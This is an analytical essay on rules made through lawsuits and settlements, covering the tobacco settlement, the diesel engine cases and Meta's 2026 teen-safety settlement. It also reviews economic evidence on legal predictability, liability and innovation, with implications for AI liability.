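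In 1997 the tobacco companies and a group of attorneys general proposed a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. It needed an act of Congress because it would have restricted private suits and expanded federal oversight of cigarettes. Congress rejected it, along with a tougher bill, in the spring of 1998. That November the four largest manufacturers, with about 97 percent of the market, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states.

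The companies promised at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and annual payments indefinitely after that. Separate deals with the other four states account for the rest of the $246 billion total. The annual sum depends on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so a state loses revenue when its residents quit. The failed national deal would have reserved a third of the money for fighting teenage smoking, but the settlement had no such restriction, and most states spent most of it on other things.

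The companies also agreed not to aim their marketing at young people. They gave up cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, and most branded merchandise, and accepted limits on sponsorship. They closed three industry organizations, including their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute. They had to open their internal documents to the public and pay for a new anti-smoking foundation.

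The settlement had two ways to keep outsiders from undercutting the companies that signed:

- **Joining early.** A small manufacturer that signed within 90 days paid nothing unless its market share grew beyond its 1998 level, or beyond 125 percent of its 1997 level.
- **Staying out.** A manufacturer that didn't sign had to put money into an escrow account for 25 years, as a reserve against future judgments. From 2007 the charge was about 38 cents a pack, roughly what the signers paid.

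The escrow charge required a statute in each state. Every settling state passed one, and a state that didn't would have risked losing part of its annual payment if the big companies lost market share. Some small manufacturers got most of their escrow money back by selling in only a few states, until legislatures changed the law to prevent it. About 41 more companies eventually joined the settlement.

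The big companies raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, from a little over $2, as soon as they had signed. Economists usually estimate that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette sales by about 4 percent, so this increase should have cut them by about 8 percent. Luff, in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, notes that the share of high school students who smoke fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 15.7 percent in 2013.

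The settlement caused only part of that fall. The comparison starts from the peak year, before the settlement, and many states raised cigarette taxes and banned indoor smoking during the same period. Luff calls the litigation moderately successful and calculates that it will make the industry pay only about a twentieth of tobacco's social cost, which was about $193 billion a year in medical costs and lost work.

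### The diesel engine suits

By the 1990s, computers controlled fuel injection in truck engines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the major manufacturers of programming the computers to behave differently in the laboratory test than on the highway. The engines passed the test, but on the highway the computers allegedly switched to a setting that saved fuel and released more nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The companies denied breaking the law. In 1998 they signed settlements worth about $1 billion, including roughly $83 million in penalties.

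The most disputed term required the manufacturers to meet limits by October 2002 that the EPA had scheduled for 2004. The Clean Air Act entitles makers of truck engines to four years' notice of a new limit, so the agency couldn't have set the earlier date with an ordinary rule.

In *Regulating by Litigation*, Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004) argue that the case was in effect rulemaking. They define regulation by litigation more narrowly than most writers do, as suits a government brings to regulate conduct it could have regulated by rulemaking but hasn't. They object to the loss of public comment and court review, and to the fact that the agency mostly chose who took part in the negotiations. They conclude that the method suits politicians and officials but does the public and the companies more harm than good. The article discloses that Caterpillar, one of the engine makers that settled,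 helped pay for the research, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

*Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms*, a comment on the later book, replies that the diesel suits were enforcement actions, as the EPA said, and should be judged by how well they punished violators, deterred others and repaired the harm. It adds that the book's account of an agency avoiding its own procedures overlooks how officials decide to bring a case.

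Each side is right about part of the settlement. The penalties and the ban on the highway setting were enforcement by any definition. The 2002 deadline is harder to classify because it governed engines not yet built. It could still count as repair, since cleaner new engines would partly make up for the trucks already on the road, which would go on polluting for years. The EPA's case therefore depends on whether the pollution the early deadline prevented was roughly in proportion to the pollution the companies had caused. If it was much larger, the agency was making policy. Trucking companies also delayed some of the expected benefit by rushing to buy older engines before the deadline.

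### The Meta verdicts and settlement

Meta faced private suits and state suits at the same time. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent toward a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to the apps.

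The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the woman on every question, Good Morning America (2026) reported, and they put 70 percent of the responsibility on Meta. Both companies promised to appeal.

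The $6 million award is trivial to Meta, but it came from a test trial for the consolidated California cases. LegalReader's *California Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Liable for Social Media Addiction* (2026) reports that those cases include more than 1,600 plaintiffs, among them over 350 families and about 250 school districts. If 350 families each received the same award, the total would be $2.1 billion. The actual total could be much higher or lower because the families' evidence varies.

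The states' own suit, filed in 2023, went to trial in Oakland on August 18. A former engineering director at Meta testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, seven times its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Legal experts thought a total that high was unlikely, if not impossible, but even a small fraction of it would have been the largest judgment in the company's history.

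On August 26, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal. New Mexico already had a verdict, and Florida's attorney general refused to sign and called the payouts "peanuts", Newsday reported.

News reports gave different totals for the settlement. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculated from the payment schedules that Meta will pay about $12.2 billion guaranteed and $17.2 billion at most, nearly all of it in ten installments. Those sums include $459 million for an older dispute over users' data. The Texas deal brings the maximum to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General calls it the largest state consumer-protection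 settlement outside tobacco. Spread over ten years, however, the guaranteed amount equals about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

The product changes below come from PPC Land's reading of the judgment and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Subject | What Meta must do for users under 18 |
|---|---|
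| Daily use | Cut off access after two hours a day across its apps, not counting messages or videos of 22 minutes or more |
| Night | Block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messages and settings |
| Notifications | Mute most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Breaks | Interrupt use at 60 and 90 minutes a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use |
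| Feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows, and let parents switch off autoplay |
| Social comparison | Hide the number of likes, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Parents | Improve the supervision tools, and let only a parent loosen the time limit, the night block or the hiding of likes |
| Harmful content | Keep existing protections, and respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports within six hours |
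| Age checks | Assess every user's age within a year, and treat a new user as a teenager if 14 days pass without an assessment |
| Children under 13 | Find and remove their accounts, and build a model to detect them |
| Public statements | Make no false or misleading claims about safety features |

Many of these terms are precise enough for an outsider to test. For example, if Meta licenses an age check from a vendor, the check can misclassify no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults, and no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. The settlement therefore mostly avoids the vagueness that defeated the order against LabMD, which required only a "reasonably designed" program.

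An independent auditor will monitor compliance, with access to Meta's data and the right to report concerns to the attorneys general. Accredited laboratories must test the age checks every year. But some of the duties are less strict. For example, Meta sets its own target for removing accounts of children under 13, subject to the auditor's view of whether it is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it must explain why and describe how it will change the model.

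Thousands of claims by individuals and school districts continue despite the settlement, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a post by the privacy group EPIC. Under its terms, the agreement sets no standard of care, and lawyers generally can't use it as evidence in those cases. But it still gives those lawyers, and the states now suing OpenAI, a detailed list of what to ask for.

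### What depends on Meta's rivals

A teenager whom Instagram locks out after two hours can open TikTok. Meta makes this point in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), where it calls the terms a "new industry standard" and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. Researchers quoted in Spangler's *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (2026) agree that the deal will work only if the other platforms join.

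The agreement gives the states a reason to bring Meta's rivals under equivalent limits. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under them, Meta's own limits tighten to one hour per app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and last for ten years instead of five. The rivals can do so by signing with the states, by falling under a new law, or by adopting the limits voluntarily and passing an audit. About $5 billion of Meta's payment also depends on all three coming under the limits, and on any of them with annual profits above $10 billion paying the states a comparable sum. A state that never meets the conditions loses its share.

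Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes this as a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and could find no precedent for it. TikTok made a similar arrangement in September, when it settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million more if enough other states settle with it, so Alabama gains if those states accept TikTok's terms. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute told Scientific American that TikTok and YouTube have "every incentive to join" because the states could otherwise sue them.

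### What legislatures had done about the same problem

Congress had passed nothing comparable. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. The main federal law on children online, passed in 1998, covers the personal data of children under 13.

Some states had gone further than the settlement. A 2024 California law sets a default limit of one hour a day on "addictive" feeds for minors, restricts notifications at night and during school hours, and hides like counts. In 2025, Virginia passed a one-hour default limit for users under 16. The industry group NetChoice challenged both laws under the First Amendment. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of the California law in place but blocked the section on like counts.

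Meta has now agreed to hide like counts in 47 states. A company can consent to a restriction that a legislature may have no power to impose, and is then poorly placed to challenge it in court. Critics can fairly call this a way around the Constitution, though Meta had excellent lawyers and chose to give up a First Amendment defense to end the states' claims.

Statutes probably also contributed to the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credited both the trial evidence and pending legislation in California. European regulators were already acting under a statute, the Digital Services Act, and in 2026 they issued preliminary findings against Meta over children under 13 and over addictive design. The maximum fine is 6 percent of annual turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's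 2025 revenue, nearly as much as the company has guaranteed the American states in total over ten years.

### Objections to making rules by settlement

The public had no chance to comment on the Meta terms, which the judge signed on August 26, the same day the parties filed them. The terms restrict millions of teenagers who had no part in negotiating them. The Justice Department, by contrast, takes public comments for 30 days on proposed settlements of pollution suits. That practice weakens the complaint about the diesel case, although the parties have already agreed on terms by the time the public can comment.

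Defenders of litigation answer that discovery uncovers information a public comment period never would. Cigarette companies hid what they knew about smoking because disclosing it would have exposed them to enormous liability, so they were very unlikely to volunteer it to an agency. Luff argues that courts proved better than legislatures or agencies at extracting such information. That is a good reason to include lawsuits in the process, but it doesn't explain why the public should be excluded once the documents have been disclosed.

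No legislature voted for these rules either, and in the tobacco case Congress had just voted down a similar package. Luff sees the record as a failure by Congress, though a critic could read that vote as a decision to leave the industry alone. Congress had exempted tobacco from several health statutes and continued to subsidize the growers, and the industry's political influence made a serious law unlikely. Luff argues that one should compare courts with the legislature that actually exists, and that on tobacco the courts did better.

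The argument is persuasive about results, but it assumes that tobacco needed more regulation and, by design, doesn't address whether courts could legitimately provide it. Attorneys general have some democratic standing, since voters elect them in 43 states, but a voter in Ohio can't remove the officials from California and Tennessee who led the negotiations.

The tobacco payments worked much like a sales tax paid by smokers, the supposed victims, as Morriss and colleagues complain. An economist might reply that cigarettes had been too cheap because their price left out medical costs borne by others. That justifies a higher price, but not letting attorneys general set it. The tax comparison fits Meta less well because its payments don't rise with use and its users pay nothing for the apps. In California, the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the money, which returns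 part of the decision to elected lawmakers. Taxpayers may bear some of the cost, however, because the states must report at least half of the money as restitution, which companies can generally deduct from taxable income.

Lawyers' fees caused a scandal in the tobacco cases. Few states could have paid for the litigation themselves, so many hired private lawyers for a share of any money recovered. Arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the lawyers who had represented Florida, Mississippi and Texas. These lawyers had taken a risk, since the industry had defeated nearly every plaintiff for forty years. But lawyers who earn billions from a settlement have a strong interest in its size and little in whether its rules work. Meta's agreement sets aside $75 million for the states' costs, less than half a percent of the settlement's maximum, though some states may also owe outside lawyers money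 from their own shares.

Finally, a settlement can protect the companies that sign it. The tobacco agreement penalized small manufacturers for growing, and its advertising limits made it harder for any new brand to become known. The agreement needed some rule for outsiders, because smokers could otherwise have switched to cheaper cigarettes from companies that had accepted no restrictions. A statute would also have bound outsiders, but legislators would have heard from them first. Meta's agreement is easier on newcomers. A new platform doesn't count until it has at least 5 million American teenage users a month who spend an average of half an hour a day on it. AI chatbots don't count at all, even if teenagers move to them when Instagram locks.

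## Whether predictable law leads to growth and innovation

Companies that object to rules made by lawsuit usually ask for a clear statute instead. Part of their argument is that people will invest and invent more if they know the law beforehand. Economists have tested parts of this claim by comparing countries' economic growth, following one judge-made rule through 35 years of decisions, and measuring research in industries where liability rose or fell.

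### Growth across countries

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for predictable law in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wanted governments to act only under "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could foresee what officials would do and plan accordingly. Someone who builds a factory already has to guess at future prices and competitors, and in Hayek's view shouldn't also have to guess how the state will treat the factory once it is built.

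Nobody can directly measure how well people predict the law, so growth researchers have mostly used "rule of law" scores, which combine survey answers and expert ratings. In *Determinants of Economic Growth* (1996), the economist Robert Barro studied about 100 countries from 1960 to 1990 and estimated that moving up one grade on a seven-grade rule-of-law scale raised growth by about half a percentage point a year. That is a large effect, but such scores measure very little about how clear the law is.

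| Index | What it mostly measures | What it covers on clarity |
|---|---|---|
| International Country Risk Guide, the source of Barro's scale | Whether people accept the courts and settle disputes peacefully | Nothing directly |
| World Bank rule-of-law indicator | Contract enforcement, property rights, police, courts, crime and violence | Very little |
| World Justice Project index | Corruption, security, rights, checks on government, civil and criminal justice | One of 44 components, on whether the government publicizes its laws and data |

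A country with honest judges and safe streets can score well on a rule-of-law index even if its statutes are vague. Haggard and Tiede (2011), in *The Rule of Law and Economic Growth*, found that the components of the rule of law are only loosely correlated among developing countries. If high scores go with fast growth, the reason could be less violence or corruption rather than clear law.

A second line of research avoids these scores by comparing legal traditions. In common-law countries, meaning England and most of its former colonies, appeals judges make much of the law by deciding disputes. Civil-law countries rely on comprehensive written codes, many derived from Napoleon's. Most countries got their tradition from a foreign power, often by conquest, so a country's later growth can't explain which tradition it has. *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes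 and Shleifer, 2008) summarizes a decade of this work and classifies 150 countries, including 42 under common law and 84 under French civil law.

*The Common Law and Economic Growth* (Mahoney, 2001) reports that common-law countries grew faster than civil-law countries between 1960 and 1992. La Porta and colleagues find a similar gap for 1960 to 2000, when income per person grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly in countries with French-origin law than in common-law countries. If two countries start with the same income per person and one grows at 2 percent a year while the other grows at 1.4 percent, the first will be about 27 percent richer after forty years.

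This result counts against the view that clear statutes produce growth. Napoleon wanted codes so complete that judges would have nothing left to interpret, and the countries that inherited his codes did worse than those where judges make law. Hayek himself came to prefer judge-made law to legislation. La Porta and colleagues also report that property rights are more secure in countries that accept court rulings as a source of law. An increase of two standard deviations in that acceptance is associated with a gain of 0.6 on a five-point scale of property rights.

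The growth gap shrinks, however, once researchers account for schooling in 1960, which was much higher in common-law countries than in French-origin countries with similar incomes. German-origin countries, which also have codes, grew faster than the common-law group, and some French-origin countries, such as France and Belgium, are rich. La Porta and colleagues call the growth results "not particularly robust" and add in a footnote that the broader evidence linking institutions to growth "has been crumbling".

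Mahoney tried to estimate whether the security of property and contracts causes growth by using a country's legal origin as an instrumental variable, an outside influence that helps isolate the effect of one factor. The method works only if legal origin affects growth solely through that security. La Porta and colleagues show that legal origin is also associated with differences in labor law, state ownership of banks, military conscription and the number of steps needed to open a business, so they advise against using it as an instrument. Critics also suspect that legal origin is a proxy for culture, politics or colonial history. La Porta and colleagues reply that these factors matter but almost certainly don't explain away the effect of law.

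Even if the growth gap were solid, it would be weak evidence on whether courts or statutes are better for growth, because common-law countries pass many statutes and judges in civil-law countries interpret their codes. Some of the best evidence that law affects investment concerns a statute. In 1964 Congress extended disclosure duties to American companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Over the year and a half in which Congress debated and passed the law, those companies' shares gained about 10 percent relative to those of unaffected companies, according to a study by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen that La Porta and colleagues describe. The law gave investors more information about companies, so the gain doesn't show that making the law clearer to companies would have the same effect.

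Clear rules can also help people plan harmful conduct that complies with them. La Porta and colleagues cite research on "tunneling", in which the insiders who control a company move its assets to themselves at other shareholders' expense. In several European cases, insiders structured the deal to satisfy precise civil-law rules. Common-law courts stop more of this conduct because they can apply a broad duty of loyalty to transactions that no specific rule prohibits.

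Ulen concludes in *Role of Law in Development* that bad law can stifle or reverse growth, but that the case for law as a central cause of growth is not strong. China fits that view, since it grew rapidly after 1978 without independent courts. Countries probably do need secure property and working courts, but the cross-country evidence can't show whether a country that already has both, such as the United States, would grow faster if it replaced negligence standards with detailed statutes.

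### Whether judge-made law becomes clearer with time

If judge-made law starts out vague but steadily becomes clearer, a legislature might do best to wait. Several theories predict that judge-made law at least improves over time. Posner argued in 1973 that judges tend to choose efficient rules, those that produce the most total benefit. In 1977 the economists Paul Rubin and George Priest offered a reason that doesn't depend on what judges want. Inefficient rules cause expensive problems, so people go to court over them more often, giving courts more chances to replace them. Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, had expressed hope for judge-made law in 1921, writing that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another."

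*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) tests Cardozo's idea with a model of dog bites. An unleashed dog bites someone, and the two facts that matter are the dog's aggressiveness, a, and how crowded the place was, d. Each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A leash is worth the trouble when a + d is at least 1, so ideally the owner is liable in exactly those cases. An aggressive dog therefore needs a leash almost everywhere, while a gentle one needs it only in a crowded place such as a playground.

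The first case to reach an appeals court raises only the question of aggressiveness. The judge picks a cutoff, A, and makes owners liable for any dog above it. The share of cases that this rule gets wrong is

A²/2 + (1 − A)²/2.

The first term covers owners of milder dogs who escape liability for bites in crowded places, and the second covers owners of fiercer dogs who pay for bites in empty places. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cutoff is 1/2, and the rule is wrong a quarter of the time.

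Later, a golden retriever bites a child on a playground. The second judge has to respect the precedent but can "distinguish" it by holding that the new case depends on a fact the first court didn't consider. The second judge sets one cutoff for crowding when the dog is mild and another when it is fierce. With cutoffs of 3/4 and 1/4, the law is wrong only an eighth of the time. A fair-minded second judge can halve the errors even if the first judge was biased. For example, if the first judge favored dog owners and set A at 0.8, the error rate falls from 34 percent to 17 percent.

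A second judge who sides with dog owners can abolish their liability altogether by setting both crowding cutoffs at 1, and the law is then wrong half the time. But Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that a second judge's changes improve the law on average, even when judges are extremely biased, because opposite biases tend to cancel while the additional fact stays in the law. They call this the Cardozo Theorem. Since changing a precedent takes effort, only judges who strongly disagree with it will bother, so a divided judiciary changes the law more often and may end up with better law.

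The theorem's conclusion is weaker than Posner's. An earlier version of the model, *The Evolution of Precedent*, finds that the law becomes fully efficient only in very special circumstances. The theorem also requires judges to refine precedents instead of discarding them, since Gennaioli and Shleifer find that overruling generally makes the law volatile and hard to predict.

More accurate law isn't necessarily more predictable, either. Under the first ruling, the retriever's owner could have concluded that a gentle dog never needed a leash, and learned otherwise only when a court awarded damages. This happens only once in the model, because there are only two relevant facts. A chatbot maker, by contrast, gives judges a new fact to consider each time it adds a feature, such as memory, a voice, or the power to spend a user's money.

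Ponzetto and Fernandez (2008), in *Case Law versus Statute Law*, present a model in which case law converges on more efficient and more predictable rules because precedent partly restrains judges who disagree with one another. Statutes don't improve in this way, so case law is better as long as the best rule stays the same, even if the legislature represents the public better than individual judges do. When society changes, the best arrangement uses both case law and statutes. AI changes quickly, so by their reasoning case law alone is poorly suited to it.

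Courts also rule after people have made most of their decisions. *Statute Law or Case Law?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2008) argues that this may tempt judges to do what is best for the parties in front of them and neglect the effect on later behavior. Suppose a court must decide whether a developer may train a model on novels. The novels and the model already exist, so allowing the copying may seem to do little harm. The harm would come later, if novelists wrote less. Judges have some reason to think ahead, because a precedent affects future cases. A legislature writing a rule for the future does not face the temptation in the same way.

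### One rule in the state courts

Posner helped test his own hypothesis in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010), which collected 461 decisions by state appeals courts between 1970 and 2005 on whether the "economic loss rule" applied to a construction dispute. Under this rule, a person who suffers only financial loss can't sue in tort. If a builder installs windows badly and the rain gets in, the homeowner can sue in tort for ruined furniture, but must rely on the contract for the cost of new windows. The same rule could protect AI developers whose agents cause purely financial harm.

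Construction made a good test because the industry was stable and similar from state to state. If judge-made law converges on an efficient rule, courts should have allowed fewer exceptions over time. They did for about twenty years, but by 2005 they were allowing more again, including ones that other states had rejected. Niblett and colleagues remark that had they written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had nearly converged.

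States also moved in different directions. Colorado's courts let homeowners sue builders in tort for financial loss, but neighboring Utah's did not. West Virginia and Maryland allowed some of these suits that Virginia refused. Florida's supreme court reversed its position in 1999 and let a home buyer sue an engineer who had missed structural defects. Niblett and colleagues link the changes to the kinds of claims plaintiffs chose to bring, the relative economic power of the two sides, and federal decisions that state courts did not have to follow.

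The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence that states disagree. The rise in unusual exceptions after 1995 is just short of statistical significance at the usual level, although it is significant if the count includes cases in which a court approved such an exception but found that the facts did not fit it. The economic loss rule also lies on the disputed border between contract and tort, and Niblett and colleagues expect courts to agree sooner on less controversial subjects.

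In 88 percent of the cases, the court either applied the rule or used an exception that most states accept, so the law was not chaotic either. A builder who worked only in Colorado could learn Colorado's rule and plan around it. But a company that offers the same chatbot in every state may have to comply with the strictest state's law or build different versions for different states. Disagreement among states also gives the company a reason to seek a federal statute, even if each state's law is clear.

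### Liability and research in particular industries

Liability can discourage research by making a new product riskier to sell, or encourage it by making a safer design more valuable. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore, compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but with less research and fewer new products when they were very high. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent.

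Liability costs were not randomly assigned to these companies, and industries with high liability costs differ from others in many ways. But the effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes. This is consistent with companies responding to liability, since courts had begun to judge product designs more strictly.

When liability is high, companies may stop selling a product altogether. *The Law and Economics of Public Health* (Sloan and Chepke, 2007), a review of evidence on lawsuits and health, concludes that product liability has had a major impact on the availability of some drugs, devices and vaccines, while any benefit to public health remains unproven. Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, is a well-known American example. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 while facing lawsuits over birth defects, although the company won most of the cases and later research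 did not support the claims. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

Sloan and Chepke find that the threat of suits seems to reduce injuries from cars, and the evidence is stronger for suits against bars that serve drunk customers. They find little evidence that malpractice suits improve patients' health. So a law that reduces liability to encourage innovation may reduce safety more in some industries than in others.

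In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defense. Suits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers at about the same time. DuPont and several others stopped selling materials for permanent implants, a business that had never earned them much.

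*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares patents on medical implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after liability risk increased for suppliers of implant materials. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents on the materials themselves did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. In 1998, Congress passed a law shielding most of these suppliers from product liability suits over implants.

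**Malpractice reform.** An earlier paper by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found that less liability can also mean less innovation. When states limited doctors' liability, for instance by capping damages, inventors in those states took out roughly 15 percent fewer patents on medical devices. The drop was largest in specialties where patients sue most often. Doctors who worry about lawsuits are more likely to buy devices that prevent mistakes, so limiting their liability shrinks the market for those devices. The reforms had no apparent effect on the most valuable patents. They also seem to have reduced defensive medicine, so a legislator would have to weigh the money saved on tests against the loss of new devices.

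American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, especially suits over planes that were decades old. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most suits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane is 18 years old. Cessna soon began making piston-engine planes again, and shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000.

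That was a threefold recovery, but only to a sixth of the peak, and the act was not the only thing that had changed. Recession, expensive fuel, the loss of tax breaks and a glut of used planes had all hurt sales in the 1980s, while the economy was booming in the late 1990s. The act also helped established companies most, because they had tens of thousands of old planes still flying. Cirrus had no old fleet to protect when it brought out a plane with a whole-aircraft parachute in 1998, and it would remain liable for each new plane for 18 years. The act therefore explains Cessna's return better than it explains the Cirrus plane, the best-known new design of the period.

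Ending manufacturers' liability for older planes doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), compared planes on either side of the age limit and found that accidents became about 14 percent less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners who could no longer count on suing flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and retired old planes. The same result is unlikely for chatbots, because a teenager in distress has much less control over what a chatbot writes than a pilot has over whether a plane crashes.

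### High liability and uncertain liability

Most of these studies concern how much liability companies faced, while the case for clear law concerns how well they could predict it. A company may be able to manage a large cost that it can predict. For example, if it pays $2 for every device it sells, it can add $2 to the price.

Legal uncertainty can delay investment even when the average cost stays the same. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a medical chatbot, and a pending appeal will decide whether the product earns $16 million or $6 million before that expense, with equal odds. Investing now yields an average profit of $1 million. If the company waits, it invests only after a favorable ruling, so it has a 50% chance of a $6 million profit, or $3 million on average. It therefore waits unless the delay would cost more than $2 million. If settled law had made earnings of $11 million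 certain, the average of the two outcomes, the company would have invested at once.

In practice, rulings that clarify the law also make it better or worse for business. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the cable company Cablevision could let customers store recorded programs on its own servers without infringing copyright. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, Josh Lerner (2011) compared American cloud-computing companies with European ones and estimated that the ruling brought the American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of investment over two and a half years. The ruling encouraged investment by clarifying the law in the companies' favor. Investors would hardly have welcomed an equally clear ruling against Cablevision.

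Trade policy provides a cleaner test. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Congress could end the low tariffs on Chinese goods in any annual review, though it never did. Membership removed that threat but left the tariffs almost unchanged. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), attribute more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005 to the removal of the threat. Even this test does not fully isolate the effect of certainty, because removing the threat of a high tariff also lowers the average tariff exporters expect.

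| What changed | Average burden | Uncertainty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability costs differed among manufacturers | Higher for some | Not measured | More research up to a point, then less |
| Patients sued implant suppliers | Higher | Higher | Implant patents fell by about a third |
| States limited malpractice liability | Lower | Probably lower | Device patents fell |
| Congress barred suits over old planes | Lower | Lower | Production partly recovered |
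| A court ruled for Cablevision | Lower | Lower | Venture investment rose |
| China joined the World Trade Organization | Slightly lower | Much lower | Exports grew |

The malpractice row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that predictable law promotes innovation. Caps on damages make awards easier to predict because they limit compensation for pain and suffering, which varies widely from jury to jury. Patenting fell anyway, so the lower level of liability apparently mattered more than the greater certainty. The familiar claim that Section 230 built the American internet industry also confuses these two effects, since that law both reduced liability and clarified it. The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer argue more carefully that regulation encourages business by protecting compliant companies from mistaken verdicts.

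### What carries over to AI

AI developers have kept releasing models while almost every question about their liability was unsettled. Legal uncertainty has not stopped them, though nobody can observe what they would have built under settled law. The medical chatbot example suggests one reason they don't wait for the law to settle. A developer that waits two years for an appeal may lose its market to a rival, and that loss can easily exceed the value of knowing the law. Organizations in slower markets, such as hospitals choosing diagnostic software, have more reason to wait.

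Small companies that build on someone else's model may be most at risk if suppliers withdraw to avoid lawsuits. A startup that makes an AI tool for emergency rooms might pay a large developer a few thousand dollars a month for access to its model. If patients could sue the developer over the startup's product, the developer might reasonably refuse medical customers, as DuPont refused implant makers. The harm would then fall on medical software rather than the developer's own research, so a legislator who checked only whether the leading developers were still investing would miss it.

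Clear statutes can discourage AI use too. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Yong Suk Lee and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to receive information about different kinds of AI regulation or no such information. Compared with the others, managers who received the information planned to use AI less, spend more on AI strategy, and spend less on training employees. These are stated intentions, and simply being reminded that rules exist may have made the managers cautious.

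Evidence of how companies behave in practice comes from Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a broad privacy statute, took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have harmed privacy, which the law was meant to protect. The statute is also vague, since it requires "appropriate" security and allows fines anywhere up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Companies had about two years' notice, but many were still unsure what to do.

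Given Viscusi and Moore's result, the most useful question for a legislator is whether AI liability is already high enough to discourage research. The answer probably differs by product. A maker of general office software faces few injury claims, and somewhat more liability might lead it to do more safety research. One verdict could bankrupt a small company that sells a companion chatbot to teenagers, and more liability might drive it out of business. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much good the chatbot does.

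## How to decide whether courts or a statute should set the standard

The evidence on growth favors neither courts nor statutes in general, so a legislator has to choose for each kind of harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two routes by asking four questions about a risky activity:

1. Who knows more about the risk, the company or the government?
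2. Could the company pay for all the harm it might cause?
3. Would anyone sue?
4. What does each route cost to run?

When courts set the standard, a company that knows its own risks better than officials do can use that knowledge if it expects to pay for the harm, whereas a statute forces it to do what the officials thought best. But a company that couldn't pay, or that nobody would sue, has reason to ignore part of the harm, and a statute can make it take precautions anyway. Courts have a cost advantage because they spend money only when someone gets hurt and sues, while an agency has to inspect companies that would never have hurt anyone, though a single suit can cost far more than an inspection.

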